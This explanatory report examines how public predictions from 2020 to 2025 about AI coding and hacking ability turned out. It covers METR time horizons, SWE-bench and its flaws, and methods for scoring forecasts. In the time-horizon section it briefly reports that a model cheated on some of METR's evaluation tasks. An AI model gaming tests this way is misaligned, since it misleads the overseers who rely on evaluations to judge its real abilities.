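# How past public predictions about AI coding and hacking turned out

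## What could AI do in coding and hacking in 2020, and what can it do now?

Between 2020 and 2025, company executives, researchers, security practitioners, government analysts and forecasting crowds publicly predicted how well AI would write software and break into computers. Some were bullish and expected AI to reach a stated ability or effect by a stated time. Skeptics thought it would take much longer or never happen. By December 2026 many of the deadlines had passed, so those predictions can be compared with what happened.

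In 2020, the best AI systems could finish a few lines of code that a programmer had started. In late 2026, they succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week, and they find flaws in real-world software.

### Programs that write code

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. The web contains a great deal of source code, so a model that learns from the web picks up programming along with English. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already continue simple code in 2020. A year later, OpenAI trained a model called Codex on public code, and GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects, put it into an editing tool named Copilot. Copilot offered code completion, in which the programmer types a description or a first line, the model suggests the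 rest, and the programmer keeps or deletes the suggestion.

An agent works with much less supervision. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, an agent is a model together with a scaffold: a surrounding program that gives the model tools and manages the loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, the model reads the output and writes the next command, and this can go on for a very long time with nobody directing each step. Recovering from mistakes matters more here than writing any single line well. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read the logs of failed runs and found that a GPT-4 model from late 2023 had failed 12 times out of 31 by repeating an action that had already not worked. For o1, an OpenAI model from 2024,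 the count was 2 out of 32. (Its commonest failing was giving up too early.)

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI tested Codex on 164 short Python functions and ran each answer to see whether it worked. Google's DeepMind tested AlphaCode on problems from Codeforces, a site that hosts timed programming contests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is closer to ordinary programming work. Its tasks are GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that real projects received, and the model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of tasks that human reviewers judged to be clear and checkable.

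Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and newer models then rose slowly to about 90%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Flat scores near the top of such a chart are therefore weak evidence that progress has stopped, and flat scores near the bottom are equally weak evidence that it hasn't started.

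### Flaws, exploits and practice targets

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. For example, a program might set aside room for 100 characters but never check how many arrive. The missing check is a vulnerability because extra characters spill into neighbouring memory. An exploit would be an input constructed to make the machine run the attacker's instructions. Finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it, and many flaws never yield a usable exploit.

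Security people also classify vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet learned of. A one-day (or n-day) is already public, but some users have not installed the fix. An attacker working on a one-day starts from a published description, which makes the task much easier, so "AI can exploit vulnerabilities" is a much stronger claim about zero-days than about one-days.

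Testers mostly use artificial targets. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, solving a security puzzle reveals a hidden string of characters, which proves that the solver got in. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, where an attacker usually has to work from machine to machine. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard division of an attack into seven steps: reconnaissance, building the weapon, delivering it, exploitation, installation, taking control, and theft or damage. A CTF puzzle typically exercises one or two of these steps, while a range requires the attacker to link them together. OpenAI's strongest models did this late in 2026 on the hardest network of the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

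### How METR measures a time horizon

A 50% score on short functions isn't directly comparable to a 50% score on GitHub issues. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a shared unit, the time a task takes a human expert, which has become the most quoted measure of AI's coding ability.

The team first worked out how long people take to do 170 tasks. These ranged from picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds) to fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) to making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours). The team timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the geometric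 mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where usable timings were missing, the researchers estimated the length.

Next the AI agent tried every task, about eight times each in the original study, and each run counted as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fitted a falling curve to each agent's record. Their formula, slightly rearranged, is

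p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers chosen for each agent so that the curve lies as close as possible to its results. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's estimates that the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% success rate on 25-minute tasks. Those two points imply a β of roughly 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 still has about a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its reliability also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found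 that the GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The 80% horizon, or one for an even higher success rate, is more useful for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is: it would take a human who has never seen the code about two hours. People often misread it as how long the AI can work, but agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they finish. People who know the code are also faster. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a newcomer's two-hour task would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

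The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found further problems with METR's time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks across 26 AI systems. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their critique does not overturn the finding of overall exponential growth.

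The measure is least reliable at long horizons, where the newest systems fall. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

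METR responded with a set of longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, puts the headline result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week. Most of the human times behind that result are estimates. Such figures are good enough to distinguish an hour from a week, but I would not use them to rank two rival models.

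### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

The entries mix two kinds of evidence, scores on named tests and time horizons, because no single test lasted the whole period.

| Date | What AI systems could do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 has a 50% time horizon of about nine seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| July 2021 | Codex gets 28.8% of short Python functions right at the first attempt; GPT-3 gets none | OpenAI |
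| February 2022 | AlphaCode finishes around the middle of the field on contest problems | DeepMind |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 has a 50% time horizon of about four minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| October 2023 | The best model tested fixes about 2% of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench | SWE-bench's developers |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 fixes 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified issues (o1: 48.9%) and rates 2727 on Codeforces (o1: 1891) | Guo and colleagues |
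| By 2025 | Agents solve CTF puzzles; Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches security practitioners, but not experts, on exploitation benchmarks | Guo and colleagues |
| By 2025 | Systems in AIxCC, a US defence research contest, find and patch zero-days in real software | Guo and colleagues |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours | Cotra |
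| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of about a human work week | Faisal |

Part of the jump from 2% to 71.7% on GitHub issues comes from a change of test, since the later score is for the filtered subset. But o3 beat o1 by almost 23 points on that same subset, and OpenAI launched the two models only months apart.

### Capability, adoption and effect

The timeline covers only capabilities, meaning what a system can do when somebody sets it a task and marks the answer. It doesn't cover adoption, which is how many people use the system and for how much of their work, or the effects of that use on programmers' speed, the number of jobs, the quality of software or the number of break-ins.

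A 2023 prediction that AI would do a junior programmer's work by the end of 2025 could have been right about capability but wrong about effect. Benchmark scores might have supported the prediction when few companies had bought the tool. Or every company might have bought it, but programmers spent the hours they saved checking its output. People who make such predictions usually don't say whether they mean capability, adoption or effect.

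Test scores can also overstate how well a system does real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are uncertain because Naam converted scores from Epoch's index into horizons instead of using direct measurements. Employees also probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve, but these two problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR's *Measuring AI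 Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had already called the link between rising horizons and real-world impact unclear.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared how quickly people worked with two Anthropic models. Every participant had the same task, making a script for training a model run faster, and was randomly assigned one of the two models. People using the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up (usually called uplift) of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it didn't test either model against working without AI.

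In hacking, the largest effects came from AI's less impressive capabilities. Guo and colleagues graded each type of attack on a four-level scale: no demonstrated effect, demonstration in research papers, demonstration in real attacks, and large-scale real use. Exploiting software flaws, the skill that CTFs test, was mostly at the research level in 2025. Phishing, deepfakes and other ways of deceiving people were already in large-scale use, and they require little more from a model than fluent text or a convincing voice.

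## How can a loosely worded prediction be scored fairly?

Many public predictions about AI come from interviews or social media posts. The people who made them often didn't define the ability they had in mind, and some gave no deadline. Two honest graders can reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction unless they first agree on what to include, how to read the words and how to treat a near miss.

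### Which claims count

The tables in later sections include a claim if a named person or organisation made it publicly between 2020 and 2025 and readers can check it using only published information. A company's forecast about its own internal figures is therefore excluded unless the company later publishes those figures.

Each entry records who made the claim and when, its wording, the event that would make it true, the deadline, and a probability if the forecaster gave one. Even a week's difference in when a claim was made can matter. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra recalls registering her predictions for 2025 on 13 December 2024. About a week later OpenAI announced o3, and the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, jumped from about 2% to about 24%. Anyone who answered the same question at New Year had much more information than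 she did.

If a forecaster gives a range of dates, the last one counts as the deadline. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code in "3 to 6 months". Jessica Taylor (2025) gave him the full six months in *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series in which she grades such claims. A prediction that says only "soon" has no deadline.

### The verdict labels

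Most of the examples below come from Taylor's collection and two other sources. One is a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. The other is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that presents the coming years of AI development as a dated story. The AI Futures Project checked its own scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

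| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The event happened by the deadline, or a skeptical claim held until its deadline | Gary Marcus, 2025: no single system will solve more than four of a set list of tasks by the end of the year. None did (Taylor) |
| Partly right | The claim had separate parts, and only some came true | *AI 2027*: in 2025 coding agents will take orders through workplace chat apps and make large changes on their own. They did work more independently, but mostly not through chat apps (AI Futures Project) |
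| Too bullish | AI had not reached the stated level by the date | *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5% (AI Futures Project) |
| Too skeptical | AI got there sooner, or further, than the claim allowed | AI Digest median: a best score of 62% on Cybench, a set of CTF puzzles, by the end of 2025. It was 82% (Epoch AI) |
| Not yet due | The deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the claim early | Ryan Greenblatt, 2025: a 50% time horizon of two weeks around the start of 2028 (Taylor) |
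| Cannot be scored | The wording names no event that an outsider could check | Elon Musk, 2024: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" (Taylor) |

Taylor graded Musk's claim "mostly false" but acknowledged that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. Musk never named a test for "smarter", so a defender could cite tasks where AI already does well and a critic could cite tasks where it fails.

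A lenient grader will overuse the label "partly right", so this report uses a fixed tolerance. A forecast of a single number counts as right if the outcome is within a tenth of it. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it is the same for everyone. *How did Leopold do?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded the forecasts of the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and called AI revenue his clearest miss. He had predicted a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure so far was $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad, especially as it was not yet April, and the grader softened the wording. The reader was right about the timing, and the verdict before mid-2026 should have been "not yet due". But if the final figure were $60 billion, the forecast would be wrong by a wide margin under the fixed tolerance.

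If a forecast gives a probability, its label depends on whether that probability is above or below 50%. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance is labeled too skeptical if it happened. This is crude, because events given a 30% chance should happen nearly one time in three. A numerical score works better.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

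Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score uses q, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen:

log score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(q)

Lower is better on both the Brier and log scores. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of about 0.69. The two differ mainly in how they treat misplaced certainty. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.81, and at 1% it rises only to 0.98. The log penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, and at 0% it is infinite. The later tables use the Brier score because one wrong "never" would make a forecaster's total infinite under the log score.

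Three forecasts from the AI Digest survey show the arithmetic. The survey had 421 respondents and was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It included questions about whether OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous abilities (low, medium, high or critical) would rise during 2025. Epoch AI published the median answers and counted all three rises below as having happened.

| Would OpenAI's rating rise in 2025? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Log penalty |
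|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Average | | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |
| Always saying 50% | 50% | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The median respondent scored slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. This is almost entirely because of the last forecast, on chemical and biological ability, and its outcome is open to dispute. OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would therefore end as ambiguous. OpenAI later rated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *Risky Business*. Epoch AI counted a rise under the new system as a yes. If a stricter grader had excluded the question,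 the average score would have been 0.14, which is much better than answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was dropped because OpenAI had stopped rating that ability.

Three questions also show almost nothing about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Suppose that 60%, 65% and 30% were exactly the right probabilities and that the events were independent. All three would still happen about 12% of the time, which is uncommon but not remarkable. Those three forecasts could have produced Brier scores from 0.12 at best to 0.42 at worst, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect about 0.23. The gap between 0.2575 and 0.25 is negligible compared with that range. The events were probably not independent, since one company was rating successive versions of the same technology, and a single strong model could raise several ratings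 at once. Larger sets need caution too, because if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated events, the number that happen will be anywhere from five to nine about 92% of the time.

### When the probability is a word

Government analysts often write "unlikely" or "highly likely" where a forecasting tournament would ask for a number. British intelligence analysts share a scale that gives a probability range for each such term, the Probability Yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Defence Intelligence, the UK's military intelligence organisation, developed a first version in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The midpoints and penalties in the table are based on the current ranges, published in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

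| Term | Range | Midpoint | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 2.5% | 0.95 | under 0.01 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75% | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
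| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100% | 97.5% | under 0.01 | 0.95 |

Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements aren't based on numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. A Brier score computed from words is therefore only approximate. If an "unlikely" event happens, for example, the penalty is 0.42 at the top of the word's range and 0.56 at the bottom. The scale has no term for an even chance. Under the guidance, analysts should avoid saying that something "might" happen, because the word suggests a likelihood without specifying one. A prediction that AI "might" or "could" do something is recorded as "cannot be scored".

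The same analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how good the evidence and reasoning are and how fast the situation is changing. An "unlikely" with low confidence still means a 25 to 35% chance.

A grader can convert a word such as "unlikely" into a probability only if the forecaster adopted a published scale, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did in January 2024. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* calls more advanced uses of AI in attacks "unlikely" before 2025, which a grader can fairly record as 30%. Musk's "probably" would fall between 55% and 75% on the British scale, but he had never adopted it, and one person may say "probably" where another would say "almost certainly". Claims like his can therefore be given a label at most, not a numerical score.

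### Measuring how late a scenario runs

A scenario such as *AI 2027* makes dozens of dated predictions that depend on one another, and it would be unhelpful to label every one of them "too bullish" because the whole story is running a few months behind. For these, the pace ratio compares the time that the scenario allowed for reaching a level with the time it took:

pace = (predicted date − start date) / (actual date − start date)

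A pace of 1 is on schedule, 0.5 is half speed and 2 is double speed. Because pace is a ratio, the same delay lowers it more when the forecast was short. An event forecast to take 24 months that took 28 has a pace of 0.86. An event forecast to take two months that took six was also four months late, but its pace is 0.33.

When the predicted wait is short, the ratio of predicted to actual waiting time depends heavily on the exact dates used. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had leading companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. The ratio ranges from about 0.28 to 0.49, depending on which days in June and October a grader picks. If the event still hasn't happened, a grader can only set an upper limit on the ratio. *AI 2027* allowed about three months for SWE-bench Verified scores to reach 85%, and nine months after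 publication the best score was 80.9%, so the ratio was below about one third.

A prediction's score also depends on the estimated starting level. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's graders explained why uplift in AI companies' software research had a pace of only 17%. The grader attributed most of the shortfall to a revised estimate of the initial uplift, and much less to how fast the uplift had grown since.

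### Measures that nobody pinned down

Amodei's 90% could refer to lines typed, lines that a company keeps, or the work of programming as a whole, and Taylor marked it false "in the relevant sense" after setting aside the count of lines. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by defining their terms in advance. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, and he defined it as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks each step) as well as he does. Taylor could therefore mark the claim false without arguing about what intelligence is.

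Even a benchmark score can be ambiguous. The 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 on SWE-bench Verified was the best of five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it because a working programmer can't see the hidden tests and choose the attempt that passes. Epoch AI's later table lists 71.7% as the state of the art after o3, but under Binksmith and colleagues' stricter rule the record was 62% in December 2024 and 70% in May 2025.

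A wrong starting figure can make a good forecast less accurate, as it did for Cotra. She predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion during 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion. The $4.5 billion came from the survey, and she suspects the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. The same growth rate from $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer. In such cases the verdict is based on the number the forecaster published, and the outcome column mentions the faulty baseline.

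Sometimes a predicted event happens in a form the forecaster didn't foresee. In January 2026 Cotra gave about a 20% chance that by the end of the year an AI could write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to write the papers. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she called the prediction ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". Scoring predictions by their spirit would let a less candid forecaster count misses as hits, so a prediction should be scored only if every sensible reading of its wording gives the same verdict.

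### Claims that change after publication

When a prediction looks likely to miss its date, the forecaster can add a condition, narrow the claim or say that readers misunderstood it. The simplest defence is to score the first published version, including any qualifications published with it. This protects forecasters as well as readers. For example, a co-author of *AI 2027* wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario was closer to an 80th-percentile fast case, and that he and others expected slower progress. People often treat the scenario as a flat prediction for 2027, but that caveat was there from the start and counts in the forecasters' favour.

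Adding a condition to a forecast after publication makes it a new claim with a new date. In August 2026 the scenario's team announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts would from then on assume AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts also allowed for other kinds of delay, such as government intervention. Announcing the change meets PHIA's standard that British analysts state how a judgement fits with, or departs from, earlier published ones. A forecast from 2025 should still be scored without the new condition.

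### Forecasters who grade themselves

Much of the public record comes from people grading their own predictions, because few others bother. They know what they meant, but they also have an interest in the result. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project put progress at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace when it averaged by category. Averaging over single predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 single predictions concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. In August it raised the grade to 70–90% after removing some older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores, where it had missed badly, and predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on pace. The two grades therefore can't be compared directly.

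Cotra used two AI models to do much of the scoring of her 2026 forecasts, and they gave different answers on whether an AI had yet organised a child's birthday party. One model's answer was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it. A forecaster's own grade is useful mainly for the outcome data behind it, which an outsider can check against the original wording.

### Who gets into the record

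Taylor found that the predictions about 2025 that she graded had mostly overestimated AI. She cautioned against reading much into that because people who make notable short-range predictions tend to expect something impressive soon. People who expect a dull year rarely post about it, and fewer people would repeat their posts. Whoever collects the predictions then selects from those that remain, and Taylor calls her own list a convenience sample. The share of predictions marked "too bullish" in a table is therefore not an estimate of how often bullish forecasters are wrong.

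A complete set of predictions is better evidence than a collection of quotations, because nobody can drop the embarrassing ones afterwards. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions each year and grades them all in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% with half credit for partial ones. Forecasters still choose what to predict, though, and can raise their score with safe predictions. The AI Futures Project admitted that one passage in its scenario, on how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour, was "an easy one" because it was already true at publication.

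Scoring only claims that an outsider can check introduces a bias. Cotra noted that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that easily specified tasks are also easier for AI. Claims about test scores are easier to check than claims about judgement or how a whole office will work, so a record of checkable claims will lean towards the things at which AI improved fastest.

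### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Even if a forecast names an exact measure, that measure may no longer track the same thing by the deadline. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that coding forecasters relied on most. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and withdrew its support 18 months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Its researchers had noticed that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. They took the 138 problems (out of 500) that o3 hadn't consistently solved over 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. In one case the tests called a new function by the name the original programmer had given it, so a correct fix with a different name failed. Other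 tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The second fault pushed scores up. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which AI companies use for training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each recite details of some official fixes. For one task, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number.

The audit's figures imply that about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all of them were impossible, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, and had found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. The 84% limit and the 87% finding are consistent if models passed some of the faulty problems by remembering the answers, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers had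 judged almost impossible. By late 2025, bad tests were lowering scores and leaked answers were raising them, but nobody can say how large either effect was.

A forecast of a benchmark score is judged against the score at the deadline, even if the benchmark later fell into disrepute. The AI Digest respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%, just inside the one-tenth tolerance. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed". A prediction that AI would fix most ordinary bugs needs other evidence. Scores also depend on who runs the test. When Epoch upgraded the software around the models in February 2026, their scores rose significantly.

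OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Its researchers then audited SWE-bench Pro and estimate, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI has retracted the recommendation.

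## What was predicted about code generation from 2020 to 2023, and what happened?

In the first years of code-writing models, most forecasts that gave a date were about small programs with a clear right answer, such as a sorting function or a contest problem. Nearly all of them expected models to succeed later than they did. People also made bolder claims about programming as a whole, but they rarely gave a date, so those claims are hard to grade.

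Many of the dated forecasts are medians, meaning the forecasters thought the event was equally likely to come before or after the date. If the one-tenth tolerance applies to the expected wait, a forecast of ten years is right when the event takes nine to eleven years, too skeptical when it takes less, and too optimistic when it takes more.

### Simple Python functions

In late 2019, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to write Python code (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, or by 2029. Only 11 people answered this version of the question. Their mean answer was 18.5 years, nine of which come from a single answer of 100 years.

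The research group AI Impacts put a similar question to much larger panels. It received 738 responses in the summer of 2022, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and 2,778 in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both rounds. Respondents were asked when it would be feasible for an AI system to write "concise, efficient, human-readable" Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would receive only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

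Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reads the resulting chart as giving AI an even chance of writing simple Python by about 2027 in the 2022 survey and by about 2025 in the 2023 survey. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander tabulated the median answers from the 2022 survey instead and got 2025, two years earlier. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half named probabilities for fixed years, which consistently produced later dates.

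*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a statistical test of the change between the two surveys. The forecast for the Python milestone moved about 2.5 years closer, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.65 years further away to 5.7 years closer, so the shift could be noise. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the surveys. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

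Both panels were probably forecasting something that had already happened. Alexander dates the milestone to 2021, the year Codex was released. That is early, since Codex still got most short functions wrong on its first attempt, but quicksort is an easy case and the survey asked only about feasibility. 80,000 Hours thinks AI may have reached the milestone in 2023 and definitely had by 2024.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the surveys at AI Impacts, did not count the Python milestone as met, according to a comment under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected that the question specified how the system had to do it. A language model has read many copies of quicksort, so it doesn't work the algorithm out from the examples alone. But the question lists what the system receives for the task and doesn't limit what it may have learned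 beforehand. On that more natural reading, 2024 is the latest defensible date for the milestone, and the 2019, 2022 and 2023 forecasts were each too skeptical.

AI experts may have placed an existing ability several years in the future because the question confused them. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. Alexander tested this explanation against five other milestones, which ChatGPT met about three months after the 2022 survey closed. The panel had predicted that those would take between four and ten years, so confusion about existing abilities can't be the whole explanation. He suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable for a moderately hard problem, and would have chosen about the same number whenever they were asked. That would explain why the forecasts became inaccurate once progress sped up.

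### A payment site from scratch

The 2023 AI Impacts survey added a larger programming task. Given a set of specifications, the AI must build a website that handles payments, including customer-facing pages, a server and secure payment integration, with no further human input. The panel gave this at least an even chance by 2028. There is no 2022 forecast to compare with this one.

By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon was about a working week. Building a small shop that connects to an existing payment company's service usually takes less time than that. Since the survey asked whether a leading lab *could* do this within a year of trying, the forecast was too skeptical. The exact date is less certain because the description required the site to be "secure", and a site can take payments correctly for months before somebody finds a security hole. Proving security would require an independent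 audit of sites that AI had built without help, a much higher bar than the one the researchers set.

### Contest problems

Programming contests were a harder test with an equally clear result. Shore's *AlphaCode and the Future of Programming*, a programmer's response to DeepMind's system, reproduces a typical problem. The program is given two strings of letters, *s* and *t*, and must decide whether someone typing *s* could end up with *t* by pressing Backspace in place of any of the letters. Each Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen. The code takes only a few lines once you see that you can work backwards from the end of both strings. The contest site then runs the program on hidden inputs and accepts or rejects it.

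DeepMind (2022) entered AlphaCode in ten simulated Codeforces contests, all newer than its training data, and reported that it performed about as well as the median competitor. *Competitive Coder*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, gives its average position as the 54th percentile, where lower is better. The system generated up to a million programs for a problem, discarded the bad ones, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. It solved 34.2% of a separate set of validation problems. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, told DeepMind that the results exceeded his expectations. He had been skeptical because even simple contest problems require competitors to invent an algorithm as well as code it.

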